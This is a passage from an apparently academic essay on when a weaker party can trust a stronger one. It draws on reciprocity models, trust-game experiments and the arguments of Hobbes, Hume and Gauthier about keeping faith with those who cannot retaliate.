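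Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the limits made the Crown's promises to lenders believable, because the king could no longer decide on his own whether to repay. They credited this change for the growth in lending and the eventual fall in interest rates. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to about 8% by the end of the decade and 3% in the 1730s.

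Later research has weakened the case for this reading. In 1996 Gregory Clark examined returns on land and other private assets over several centuries and found no break around 1688. This suggests that the revolution did little to make private property in general more secure, although lending to the Crown could still have become safer. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution and rose in wartime, so if the limits reassured lenders, they did so slowly. David Stasavage has argued that it also mattered which party held power, because the government could borrow more cheaply under the Whigs, who had closer ties to its creditors.

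The increase in debt is also hard to interpret, because England was at war with France for most of the 1690s and would have needed to borrow under any constitution. Higher taxes also gave it more money for repayment. The limits probably helped, but they were not sufficient, and they mainly protected people with influence in Parliament, which most of the population did not have.

Limits on a ruler work only if somebody enforces them. In a model by Dragu and Polborn (2021), a ruler depends on officials to carry out his policies, and the officials risk punishment for illegal acts once he has lost power. Suppose he values an illegal policy at 10 if they carry it out fully and a legal one at 7. If fear of later punishment leads them to put in half the effort, the illegal policy is worth only 5 to him, and he chooses the legal one. But the officials face a coordination problem, so the same law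 may restrain the ruler if they expect one another to hold back and fail if they don't. They also have to believe his rule may end, because otherwise they would have no reason to fear punishment for obeying him.

### Whether gratitude can replace a remedy

If B can offer none of these assurances, A may still hope that B will be grateful for its help, and the chance of gratitude can make up a small shortfall in A's expected payoff. Suppose B gives A all of the first prize in the two-round example, and a grateful B would also share the second prize equally. A would then need only a one-in-five chance that B is grateful, because 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1.

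B has little to be grateful for if it has already given A everything it had. A could do B a favour by taking only half of the first prize. But then, even if B were certain to be grateful and share the second prize equally, A would end up with 1.0, which is less than the 1.1 it could get by fighting. The more of the first prize A leaves to B, the more of the second prize A needs in return to do better than fighting.

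A can't learn much from what B promises before the shift, because an ungrateful B has the same reason as a grateful one to say it will never forget. B's treatment of earlier allies after they stopped being useful to it would be better evidence. If B is an organization, its gratitude may also be lost when the person who felt it leaves. A new chief executive may feel none towards a supplier who kept the company going ten years earlier.

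## Reciprocity as a motive, and how unequal partners behave in experiments

A grateful stronger party returns a favor even though nobody could force it to. Economists model gratitude as part of a preference for helping people who have been kind and hurting people who have been unkind, even when doing so leaves one worse off. Predicting what a party with this preference will do requires a measure of kindness, and by the usual measures some weaker parties can't count as kind no matter what they give.

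### How economists measure kindness

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, built the first model of this sort. How kind you are to someone depends on how much you give them compared with what you could have given, and on what you believed would follow from your choice. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, extended the idea to games in which the players take turns and can revise their opinions of each other along the way. Weaker parties usually have to move first, so this version suits the problem better. Kindness is measured from the midpoint of what you could have given:

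kindness = what you expect to give − ½ (the most you could have given + the least you could have given)

Kindness here is the amount someone gives you minus the midpoint of what they could have given. If they could have given anything from 0 to 10, giving 8 is a kindness of 3 and giving 2 is a kindness of −3. The midpoint excludes wasteful options, such as destroying property, because otherwise almost any choice would look kind by comparison.

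A party that cares about reciprocity then maximises

own payoff + *Y* × (its kindness to the other) × (the other's kindness to it, as it sees it)

where *Y* is zero for a purely self-interested party and larger for one that cares more. Two positive numbers multiply to a positive one, and so do two negative numbers, so the party gains by answering kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness.

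Take the starting case of the trust game again. Without reliance, the weaker party A and the stronger party B have 10 each. If A relies and B honours, they get 15 each, and if B exploits, B gets 30 and A gets 0. Suppose A expects fair treatment with probability *p*. By relying, A expects to give B 15*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 30 − 15*p*, whereas by declining it would give B 10. The midpoint is 20 − 7.5*p*, so A's kindness is 10 − 7.5*p*. B can give A either 15 or 0, so its own kindness is 7.5 if it honours and −7.5 if it exploits. Exploiting brings B 15 more in money, and honouring brings it 15*Y*(10 − 7.5*p*) more in satisfaction. B therefore honours when

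*Y*(10 − 7.5*p*) ≥ 1

At equilibrium, A's expectation is correct. B always honours if *Y* is 0.4 or more and always exploits if *Y* is below 0.1. Between those values, B honours some of the time, though Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger prefer to read this as some members of a population honouring and others not. At *Y* = 0.2, two-thirds of them honour, which is exactly the chance A needed to make relying worthwhile. So a moderate taste for reciprocity can make reliance rational in a single encounter, with no future dealings and no reputation to protect.

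The formula oddly implies that the more confident A was of fair treatment, the less kind its reliance was, because A expected to hand over less.

### What power does to kindness

If B has a good fallback, A can do less for it. Write *d* for what B gets if A declines. A's kindness becomes (30 − 15*p* − *d*)/2, and the *Y* that B needs for a two-in-three chance of honouring rises with *d*:

| Stronger party's fallback *d* | Weaker party's kindness in relying | Smallest *Y* that makes relying worthwhile |
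|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | none |

A better fallback means the stronger party loses less by cheating in repeated dealings. It also makes the weaker party's contribution less of a favour. Gratitude is therefore not an independent safeguard against a party that can do without you, because the same kind of power weakens both gratitude and the self-interested motive to cooperate.

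A weaker party that has no choice is worse off still. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger point out that if a player has only one option, taking it is neither kind nor unkind. By that reasoning, a conscript's service or a captive's labour gives the stronger party no kindness to return, however valuable it is. Rabin makes the same point with the prisoner's dilemma. If the stakes are small enough, two players who are free to choose may each cooperate out of regard for the other. But if one player has to cooperate, the other always defects, because it feels no goodwill towards a partner that had no choice.

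Desperation can have the same effect as compulsion. Suppose A's fallback drops from 10 to 0. Declining now leaves A no better off than exploitation would, and it leaves B worse off, so it is wasteful by Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's definition and is excluded from the midpoint. Relying is then compared only with itself, so A's kindness is zero. A's threshold for relying also reaches zero at this point. By destroying A's alternatives, B can therefore both ensure that A relies on it and remove its own reason to repay.

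With a fallback of 3, however, A's kindness is the same as with a fallback of 10, because the measure includes what A gives but not what A risks. Such a sudden change from full credit to none is hard to believe. Rabin says psychologists have found that people discount involuntary kindness, but less completely than his model does. His model also leaves out altruism. A stronger party might treat a helpless one well out of pity, but then the good treatment would not be a response to anything the weaker one did.

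### Whether a good bet can be a kindness

Rabin's model and Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's define wasteful options differently, and the difference matters. In Rabin's model, whether an option is wasteful depends on what the player believes. If A is confident that B will honour its reliance, A expects relying to bring each of them 15 and declining to bring each of them 10. Declining is therefore wasteful, so relying does not count as kind. B then has no kindness to repay and exploits A's reliance.

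Isoni and Sugden (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, call this the Paradox of Trust. In the starting case, relying on B is kind by Rabin's definition only if *p* is below two-thirds, which is exactly when relying is a bad bet for A. B would therefore be grateful only if A should not have relied on B. If people were like this, gratitude could never make it rational to rely on anyone.

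Some people may feel no need to return a favor that was done out of self-interest. Isoni and Sugden imagine a worker whose employer pays her more than he needs to because he expects her to work harder in return. She could reason that the high wage is a sophisticated way of raising profits, and that she may therefore act from self-interest too. A stronger party could reason the same way about a weaker one that came to it for protection.

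Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger count an option as wasteful only if it is wasteful whatever the other side might do. Declining is not wasteful in the starting case, because it protects A if B turns out to be an exploiter. *Modelling Kindness* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2018) adds that friends who treat us well partly because they enjoy our friendship are still being kind, which seems right. But Isoni and Sugden found games in which the 2004 definition counts an offer as kind only because one of its possible outcomes would hurt the recipient. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger accepted that this was a flaw and revised the definition. The revision leaves the results above unchanged.

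Isoni and Sugden's own solution is to drop kindness. They describe a different motive, reciprocal cooperation, which is a willingness to do your part in a practice that benefits everyone as long as the others do theirs. B could then honour A's reliance without regarding it as a favour. But the practice has to benefit B. If B's fallback is 15, honouring A's reliance leaves it no better off than if A had stayed away, so this motive gives it no reason to honour. (The philosopher Philip Pettit suggests another motive, the wish to keep the good opinion that trust expresses.)

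### What happens when more is at stake

A weaker party needs reciprocity most when it has a lot to lose, and the models make opposite predictions about that case. In Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 4*X* and mutual defection *X*, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 6*X* and leaves the other with nothing. Rabin scales kindness to lie between −1 and ½, and in this game cooperating has a kindness of ½ and defecting −½, whatever *X* is. Repaying a partner's cooperation is worth the partner's kindness (½) times the difference between those two values (1), which is ½. Defecting brings an extra 2*X*, so the two cooperate only if *X* is at most ¼. Rabin proves that in any game with high enough stakes, the only possible outcomes are ones that self-interest alone could sustain.

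Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger measure kindness in money, so a larger gift is a greater kindness. If every payoff in the starting case is 100 times larger, the gain from exploiting grows 100 times and the satisfaction from reciprocating grows 10,000 times. The *Y* B needs in order to reciprocate therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.002. They acknowledge that this is partly due to the choice of units, because the reciprocity term is in dollars squared and switching from dollars to cents would change the prediction. Taking the square root of that term would remove the effect. They chose the simpler formula, and mention Nelson's argument that reciprocity becomes less important as stakes rise to a moderate level and regains its importance when they are very large.

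Rabin argues from intuition that most people would refuse 10 cents out of a dollar if someone else kept the other 90, but hardly anyone would refuse $1 million because someone else was keeping $9 million. Steffen Andersen and colleagues later tested the idea in north-east India with ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. The sums were worth up to about 1,600 hours of work, and at the highest stakes almost nobody refused even a low offer. This supports Rabin on punishing unkindness, but it is weaker evidence about repaying kindness, because a party can be too poor to afford revenge and still feel bound to return a large favour.

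Rabin also borrows an example from Robyn Dawes and Richard Thaler. Farmers near Ithaca, New York, leave vegetables on a roadside table with a cash box, and enough people pay to make this worthwhile. But the box has only a narrow slit for the money, and the farmers attach it to the table.

A weaker party may be able to divide an exchange into many small ones, so that the stronger party never faces a single large temptation to cheat. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger analyse this with the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or go on. If one player goes on and the other then stops, the first ends up with 1 less than if it had stopped, and the other with 2 more. Self-interested players stop at once, by backward induction. But if there are *M* turns and the last player's sensitivity to reciprocity, *Y*, is above 2/*M*, both go on to the end. This threshold is 0.2 with ten turns but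 only 0.02 with a hundred, since by the end the last player has received a long series of favours. Even a last player who cares nothing for reciprocity will go on until its final turn, provided the game is long enough and the other player is reciprocal enough. So a supplier worried about a large customer might ship a little at a time, though it should expect any trouble to come with the last delivery.

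### How much of the repayment is reciprocity

In 1995, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe ran the best-known experiment on trust, described in EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. They gave each member of 32 anonymous pairs $10. The first mover could send any part of it to the second, and the experimenters tripled whatever was sent. The second mover could then return as much or as little as they liked. No one, including the experimenters, could connect a decision with the person who made it, so reputation and fear of punishment had no influence. If everyone were purely self-interested, nobody would send anything.

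Thirty of the 32 first movers sent something, $5.16 on average. Of the 28 second movers who had been sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and 12 returned more than their partner had sent. First movers who sent $5 received $7.17 on average, and those who sent all $10 received $10.20. On average, first movers got back about 50 cents less than they had sent.

Berg and colleagues then ran the game with new pairs who had read a summary of what the first 32 pairs had done. First movers sent hardly any more, but they now made an average profit of $1.10, and only six of 24 second movers returned a dollar or nothing. The difference in paybacks was borderline statistically significant. If it is real, knowing that others repay trust can lead people to repay it even when nobody will know what they did.

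The basic result has held up in replications. FORRT's *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* lists a successful replication by Ortmann and colleagues (2000), who changed how they presented the information and prompted players to think strategically. In 2011 Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin combined 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, first movers sent half of their money, and second movers returned 37% of what they had available to return. When the experimenter triples the transfer, first movers get back about $1.11 for every dollar they send at that rate. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) reports that first movers lost money on average in many studies. Overall, sending money to a stranger in this game roughly breaks even, which makes it a poor investment for anyone who dislikes risk.

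In 2004, James Cox's *How to identify trust and reciprocity* used three games to separate what second movers returned because they had been trusted from what they would have given anyway. The first was the standard game. In the second, first movers could send money but second movers could not return any. In the third, second movers started with the same amounts as in the standard game, but their partners had not provided the money. Second movers gave their partners an average of $4.94 when the partner had chosen to trust them and $2.06 when no one had. Nearly three-fifths of the money returned in the standard game was therefore a response to trust, and the rest was generosity or a dislike of unequal outcomes. First movers sent an average of $5.97 when they could hope for a return and $3.63 when they couldn't.

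Cox's third game nearly tests the prediction about parties that have no choice. Its second movers had nothing to be grateful for, and they gave less than half as much. They still gave something, though, whereas a model of pure reciprocity predicts that they would give nothing. Isoni and Sugden cite a similar comparison by McCabe and colleagues, in which people were more likely to give up money after a partner had trusted them than when they faced the same choice with no history.

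*Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* reports a direct test of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model by other researchers, who asked players what they believed and recorded what they did. About 80% of first movers chose what would serve either their own payoff or their taste for reciprocity, and nearly all the others were kinder than the model predicts. Second movers behaved broadly as the model predicts, which is encouraging because the stronger party usually moves second.

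### Whether the weak trust the strong

In the standard trust game, the second mover can keep what the first mover sends, but the players are otherwise equal. Schilke, Reimann and Cook (2015), in *Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange*, varied how much each side depended on the other. In all four studies the weaker side trusted more, although Hardin's account implies that it should trust less because it is easier to replace.

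Two of the studies are the investment game and the negotiation described earlier. *Who you gonna trust?* (Reimann and Schilke, 2015) describes the other two, which asked participants to imagine being a typist with a possible new client. They could type a free sample and trust the client to come back with paid work, or save their time. Some read that they urgently needed the business, and others that the client depended on them. Participants in the powerful position were significantly less willing to type the sample.

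On its own, this result could reflect the needy typist's worse fallback. But in the fourth study Schilke and colleagues also measured what participants felt and believed. Having little power made people hope more strongly that the client would be benevolent. People who hoped for this more also thought it more likely, and those who thought it more likely trusted more. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means coming to believe something because you want it to be true. The evidence for the order of these steps is statistical. Someone who already thinks well of a client might also hope for more from them, so this order is less secure than the finding that weaker parties trust more.

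If the explanation is right, weaker parties make their worst mistakes when they are least able to absorb the losses. Suppose A's fallback is worth 3, fair treatment is worth 15 and exploitation means a loss of 30. Relying on the stronger party is then worthwhile only if the chance of fair treatment is above about 73%. The true chance is 60%, but hope raises A's estimate to 80%. A therefore relies on the stronger party and loses 3 on average, when it could have kept 3 by staying away. A party in that position should get an opinion from someone who doesn't need the deal.

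A follow-up, *Power, whether situational or durable, decreases both relational and generalized trust* (Schilke, Reimann and Cook, 2016), extended the claim to lasting power and to trust in people generally. Other experiments suggest that insecurity is part of the cause, because people whose hold on power is unstable worry about losing it and trust less. This also matters for the weaker party, because the stronger party may be too suspicious to begin an arrangement that requires it to take the first risk, as caravans did when they paid villages in advance.

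### Whether the strong repay it

These studies measure who trusts, but to learn whether the trust was deserved, we need to look at what people do when they hold the power. In the first trust experiment, over two-fifths of the second movers who had received more than a token transfer kept everything or nearly everything. Dunning and colleagues found much higher rates of repayment, but their second movers could only give back half or keep it all, and people may find it easier to keep a little too much than to keep everything.

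Ronald Bosman and Frans van Winden studied a harsher kind of power in 2002 with the power-to-take game. Both players first earn some money. One then announces what percentage of the other's earnings she will take, and before she takes it, he can destroy as much of his own money as he likes. On average the powerful players claimed nearly 60%. About a fifth of the others destroyed money, and most of those destroyed all of it. The game shows how ordinary people used the power to take from someone who had done nothing for them, so it doesn't test whether they would repay a favour. It also shows that anger gives the weaker player some protection, though most of the weaker players destroyed nothing.

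Inequality can also lie in what each side gains by cooperating. Martin Beckenkamp and colleagues compared repeated prisoner's dilemmas with equal payoffs to ones in which one player did better than the other. People cooperated less in the unequal games, and the players who gained less from cooperation defected more. One explanation, from the theory of repeated games, is that those players had less to lose if cooperation broke down. They may also have thought the division unfair. Either way, a stronger party is a less reliable partner if it gains less from the arrangement than the weaker one does, which is often the case because it started with more.

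A stronger party might also be able to enforce cooperation, which would at least give it a reason to take part. Jonathan Bone and colleagues tested this by letting players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma pay to punish each other, with one player's punishments doing more damage. In 2015 they found that players responded to a partner's cooperation by cooperating, and that punishment didn't increase cooperation. In 2016 they let players vary how much they cooperated, in case the earlier all-or-nothing choice had hidden an effect, but punishment by the stronger player still didn't increase cooperation. These results don't settle the question, because, as Colnaghi and colleagues point out, other experiments on unequal punishment have found it more effective.

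The most informative recent experiment combines gratitude with promises. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, set up markets of seven employers and ten workers for 15 periods. An employer offered a wage and asked for a level of effort, and any worker who accepted could then work as hard or as little as they liked. Before the market opened, some employers saw examples of real workers who had behaved well in earlier sessions, and others saw examples of workers who had behaved badly. Bartling and colleagues also varied what employers could do:

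| Setting | Must the employer pay the promised wage? | Can the employer recognise past workers? | Effect of high initial trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement | No | No | None |
| Medium enforcement | Yes | No | Positive at first, then fades |
| Strong enforcement | Yes | Yes | Large and lasting |

Under weak enforcement, employers promised high wages and then paid very low ones. Workers soon learned to ignore the promises, and even those who were willing to repay a generous employer stopped making an effort. Employers then had nothing to gain by keeping their word. The employers were the ones who could promise and not pay, and they also had more workers than they needed. Many of these employers would presumably have repaid a kindness in a trust game. Farrell's argument about impunity predicts this result.

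Once employers had to pay what they promised, some workers repaid high wages with hard work, but others did the minimum whatever they earned. On average, high wages cost employers more than they brought in, so employers who had begun with high trust slowly lowered their offers. High trust lasted only when employers could also recognise workers from earlier periods and so pay well only those who had repaid them. Employers who began with low trust offered low wages from the start and never discovered which workers would have repaid higher ones. Even in the most trusting markets, cooperation fell near the end, as it tends to when people know which round is the last.

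Bartling and colleagues varied employers' trust in workers, which runs in the opposite direction from a weaker party's trust in a stronger one. But the mechanism should work in both directions. Most groups contain some people who repay trust and some who don't, and the two look alike at first. A weaker party would need a way to identify the stronger partners who repay trust and deal with them instead, which it can't do if it has no alternatives.

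### From five dollars to a livelihood

In the laboratory, the stronger player can't evict her partner or have him arrested, and neither has power over the other after the session ends. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) reviews the difficulties of using the trust game to measure trust even within those limits. Experimenters also usually assign power at random. People who have spent years competing for power or holding it may be more or less grateful than the average student, and random assignment can't show which.

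Averages also mislead a party that depends on only one other. A lender with a thousand borrowers can tolerate two in five repaying nothing, because the rest make up for it, but a tenant has only one landlord. If that landlord is one of the two in five who give nothing back, the generosity of other landlords doesn't help, and the tenant usually finds out only after signing the lease. The figures from trust games are therefore a reasonable starting estimate of how likely a human stranger is to return a small favour, but a weaker party with a lot to lose needs evidence about the particular party it is dealing with.

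When the more powerful party is an organisation, the evidence applies only to the people who make its decisions, and only if they are free to act on what they feel. A bank manager may be grateful to a customer who stayed with the branch through a bad year and still have to follow the lending rules.

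## Whether a rational agent would keep faith with those who cannot punish it

A stronger party that feels no gratitude might still keep its word if it thought that reason required it. Thomas Hobbes attributed the opposite view to a character he called the Foole, in a 1651 passage reprinted in Standard Ebooks' *Of Other Laws of Nature*. The Foole admits that breaking an agreement is unjust, but asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, particularly when the gain would let a man ignore other people's blame and even their power.

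### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Hobbes argues that it is reasonable to keep an agreement when the other side has already done its part, which is the case that matters most to a weaker party. He says that if an act was likely to ruin you, a lucky result does not make it reasonable. He then argues that without a common power to keep the peace, nobody can survive by his own strength, so everyone needs allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him can keep his allies only while they fail to see the danger, and he can't sensibly count on their mistake. Hobbes makes a similar argument against seizing a throne by rebellion, because even if the rebellion succeeds, nobody could reasonably have expected it to, and its success teaches others to try.

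Hobbes's reply to the Foole depends on how likely a man is to lose his alliances by cheating and how much they are worth to him. Suppose that breaking an agreement would gain him 50, that his alliances are worth 200, and that he has an even chance of losing them if he cheats. He should keep his word, because he would lose 100 on average by breaking it. If he is so strong that his alliances are worth only 60, the expected loss is 30, which is less than the gain, and the Foole is right that cheating is rational. Power may also lower his chance of losing his alliances by helping him hide the breach or silence those who know about it.

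Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that nobody is strong enough to be beyond punishment, because the weakest man can kill the strongest, either by stealth or by joining others who face the same danger. He allows that nature may have made people unequal, but says they should still treat one another as equals, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. This argument gives people a reason to respect someone whose refusal would prevent peace.

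Gratitude is also one of Hobbes's laws of nature. A person who accepts a free gift should try to give the giver no reason to regret it, because otherwise people would never begin to help or trust each other. But a party that needs no more gifts would lose little if people stopped giving. Hobbes's reasons for keeping faith hold for anyone who needs other people, but the Foole asked about someone who no longer needs them.

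### Creatures that cannot make their resentment felt

A century later, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He concluded in *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry*, that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could have no property that we had to respect, and only our compassion and kindness would limit what we did to them.

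Hume reaches this conclusion because he thinks rules of justice oblige us only where they are useful. Nobody needs rules about owning air, which is unlimited, and after a shipwreck people may seize whatever will save them. He thinks a great enough inequality of power also makes the rules useless, because the stronger side suffers no inconvenience from ignoring them.

The difference between gentle usage and justice matters to someone who has to rely on a promise. Suppose a landowner promises an old servant a cottage for life if she will work for him a few more years without pay. Humanity forbids him to let her starve afterwards, but only justice requires him to give her the cottage. If she is as helpless as Hume's creatures, she can expect food and shelter at most, so working unpaid for the cottage would be a mistake.

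Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, argues that duties of humanity need not be weaker than duties of justice. He relies on Hume's earlier *Treatise*, in which a father has a duty to care for his children and a rich man has a duty to share some of his surplus with the needy. The law in Hume's Britain also required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants. On Sugden's reading, the two kinds of duty differ in their psychological cause. Sympathy moves us directly to help a child, but we see the value of repaying a particular debt only by seeing the value of the general rule that debts be repaid.

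The correction is fair, since Hume plainly thought cruelty to the helpless was wrong. But it is less reassuring for someone who depends on a stronger party with no sympathy for them. The parish paid because the law made its ratepayers contribute, and no such law protects Hume's creatures.

The stronger party is also a poor judge of who is helpless. Hume writes that Europeans' great superiority over the American Indians tempted them to imagine that the Indians were helpless, and that they threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The Europeans profited from believing that they owed the Indians nothing, and Hume's wording suggests that they were mistaken about the Indians' helplessness. As Sugden notes, though, Hume doesn't explain why their conduct was unjust.

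Hume's remarks on women show how a weaker group may avoid this fate. He thinks that men, if united, are strong enough to keep women in a condition like slavery, as they do in many nations. But he says women can usually break up this alliance through their charm and skill in dealing with people. In Emerson's terms, each man depends on particular women, so the men can't act as a single stronger party.

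### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to give the Foole a better answer. He argued that a purely self-interested agent would do well to become a constrained maximizer, someone who keeps fair agreements with others who are disposed to keep theirs, even when breaking them would bring a greater benefit. A straightforward maximizer does whatever benefits it most each time. To avoid being exploited, a constrained maximizer doesn't cooperate with people it expects to cheat.

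The argument requires people to be partly readable, or what Gauthier calls "translucent". As Koons (1994) explains, Gauthier's central claim is that others are more likely to take you for a constrained maximizer if you are one. People prefer to deal with partners who seem honest, so an honest agent gets more chances to cooperate.

Gauthier scales the payoffs so that an agent gets 1 when it exploits a cooperative partner, who gets 0. Each gets *u*″ when both cooperate and *u*′ when neither does. Suppose that everyone else is a constrained maximizer. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate, and let *q* be the chance that a straightforward maximizer passes for a constrained one and exploits its partner. Otherwise both sides get *u*′. A constrained maximizer then receives on average

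*u*′ + *p*(*u*″ − *u*′)

and a straightforward one receives

*u*′ + *q*(1 − *u*′)

Being constrained pays better when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′) / (*u*″ − *u*′)

The right-hand side is the number of fair deals that one successful exploitation is worth, counting only what each adds to the fallback. If *u*″ is 2/3 and *u*′ is 1/3, exploiting a partner adds 2/3 and a fair deal adds 1/3, so a constrained maximizer must find willing partners more than twice as often as a cheat does. With a fallback of 0.6, the required ratio is 6:

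| Fallback *u*′ | *p*/*q* must exceed | If *p* is 90%, a cheat must pass less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.33 | 2 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 15% |
| 0.65 | 21 | 4% |
| 0.67 | no finite ratio | none |

The better an agent can do alone, the less it gains from exploiting someone, but its gain from dealing fairly shrinks much faster. A disposition to deal fairly is therefore hardest to justify for an agent that does nearly as well alone as it does by cooperating.

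The same formula applies to the trust game, where the stronger party moves second. With the starting payoffs, *p*/*q* must be above (30 − 10)/(15 − 10), or 4. Repeated dealings had to last the same number of rounds on average, because one exploitation is worth four fair deals in both cases. A character that others can read can therefore replace a long future as a reason to keep faith, even when the parties meet only once.

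### When the weaker party cannot read the stronger

If the weaker party can't tell an honest partner from a cheat, *p* and *q* are equal and the ratio is 1. Constraint is then never the better choice, because exploiting someone always brings more than a fair deal. Slight skill at telling them apart isn't enough either. If an honest stronger party convinces people 60% of the time and a cheat convinces them 40% of the time, the ratio is 1.5, and every row of the table requires a higher one.

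Weaker parties often have this difficulty. A small supplier may meet only a large customer's purchasing agent and never the people who will decide whether to pay. A rich cheat can also spend money to look honest, which raises *q*. That hurts an honest stronger party too, since it gains little from its honesty if its partners can't tell it from a convincing cheat.

Gauthier's argument also needs enough honest people to begin with. If only a fraction *r* of the others are constrained maximizers, the agent sometimes trusts a cheat and loses its fallback. The ratio it needs then rises by

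(1 − *r*)*u*′ / *r*(*u*″ − *u*′)

When half the others are constrained, the required ratio rises from 2 to 3 with a fallback of 1/3, and from 6 to 15 with a fallback of 0.6. As the constrained share *r* approaches zero, the required ratio grows without limit. This extra term matters less to a stronger party that always moves second, because its partner has already taken the risk.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, repairs several details of the argument but still finds it defective. He contends that it works only for a single agent who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Rational agents would also choose their own dispositions, and each one's best choice depends on what the others choose. If everyone expects everyone else to cheat, nobody gains by keeping faith.

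Gauthier's standard for a fair agreement raises another difficulty. As Koons explains, Gauthier measures each side's gains against a baseline, a state of nature without coercion. If the landlord gets 6 from a willing tenant but could seize 7 by force, the 7 doesn't count on this measure, so the landlord gains from cooperating. But a self-interested landlord will compare 6 with 7. Eriksson's *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022) quotes Peter Vanderschraaf's objection that Gauthier's baseline already contains too much of the morality Gauthier hopes to derive. The tenant would be safe with a landlord who accepted that baseline, but self-interest alone gives the landlord no reason to accept it.

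### Those who have nothing to offer

Some people need more from a stronger party than they can ever contribute. With such a partner, *u*″ is below *u*′, so the stronger party doesn't gain by keeping faith, however well everyone can read each other's dispositions. Gauthier accepted this. Sugden quotes him as saying that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

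Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject justice as mutual advantage, the view that justice consists of the rules that self-interested people would accept because everyone gains from them. They argue that a theory is not about justice if it leaves out the people who most need protection. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, replies that the theory doesn't have to limit its benefits to people who contribute, and uses a game to support this.

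Eriksson describes a version of the game from Vanderschraaf's later book. In each round, members of a community pair up at random, and one member of each pair, the provider, may produce a good and offer the other, the recipient, a share. An active recipient who dislikes the offer can destroy the good, but an inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider could safely keep everything. The same person may be a provider in one round, an active recipient in another and an inactive recipient in a third.

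The community divides its members into the innocent and the guilty. A provider becomes guilty by offering an innocent partner less than half of the goods, whether or not that partner could have resisted. Other providers then give the guilty person nothing, and active recipients reject that person's offers and destroy the goods. A provider who cheats a helpless person therefore loses out in later dealings with others, even though the victim does nothing.

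Able people can gain from this rule because they are sometimes helpless themselves. Suppose a share is worth its square root, so a whole good is worth 1 and half of it is worth about 0.71. A provider who gives half to someone helpless loses 0.29, and the recipient gains 0.71. Someone who is always either giving to the helpless or helpless herself gains overall from equal sharing if she is helpless more than about 29% of the time. Eriksson reports the same threshold, 0.2929, from Vanderschraaf's analysis of an agent who meets only inactive recipients when acting as the provider.

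This shows that a convention can protect people who have no means of retaliating. Eriksson objects that the able could do better by sharing with everyone except those who will always be helpless, since the same goods would then go to fewer people. A provider who turned away a permanently helpless person would save 0.29 each time and lose nothing later, because that person will never be able to provide anything in return. The threat of punishment can make almost any rule stable, including this narrower one, and Eriksson finds nothing in Vanderschraaf's model to explain why self-interested people would choose the more generous rule.

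*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* helps to locate the disagreement. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the charge that such a theory cannot possibly protect the vulnerable, which a single example is enough to answer, from the charge that it does not guarantee their protection. Vanderschraaf has answered the first charge. A weaker party with a decision to make is more concerned with the second, since it needs to know which convention its own community follows. (Vanderschraaf himself worries that a theory without a contribution requirement may include too much, perhaps even embryos and some animals.)

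The game shows why it matters whether the stronger party expects to be helpless one day. A judge who might someday stand trial has a reason to support fair trials for everyone. A stronger party that will never be helpless has no such reason to support the convention, and can ignore it if others can't punish the violation.

It is hard to show that everyone contributes something. Eriksson considers the suggestion that people with severe disabilities contribute by loving those who support them. This would leave out anyone with unlovable providers, and a provider could abuse a dependent person who had to keep showing love in order to eat. Another suggestion is that everybody contributes by obeying the law, but a self-interested party would give up very little in return for the restraint of someone who could do hardly any harm.

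### Fair reciprocity without self-interest

These difficulties come partly from assuming that the stronger party cares only about its own advantage. In 1991 Allan Gibbard distinguished mutual advantage from fair reciprocity, an ideal he found in the work of John Rawls. A person moved by fair reciprocity wants to give a fair return to those who have done their part, even when cheating would be safe. A stronger party with this motive would respond to what the weaker party contributed, whether or not the weaker party could punish it.

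Brian Barry's criticism of mutual advantage explains why that difference matters. He argued that terms which merely reflect the balance of power resemble a truce, and either side has reason to reopen them when the balance changes, as in the commitment problem. Someone moved by fairness still has a reason to keep to the terms after that change.

Fair reciprocity still leaves out people who can give nothing in return. Allen Buchanan opposed it for this reason and defended what he called subject-centred justice, in which people have claims because of their own characteristics rather than their contributions. He also pointed out that whether someone can contribute depends on how a society organises its cooperation. In Eriksson's example, a person who cannot walk is disabled in a society that relies on stairs but not in one with plenty of ramps. If the stronger members choose the building plans,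 they partly decide who can reciprocate.

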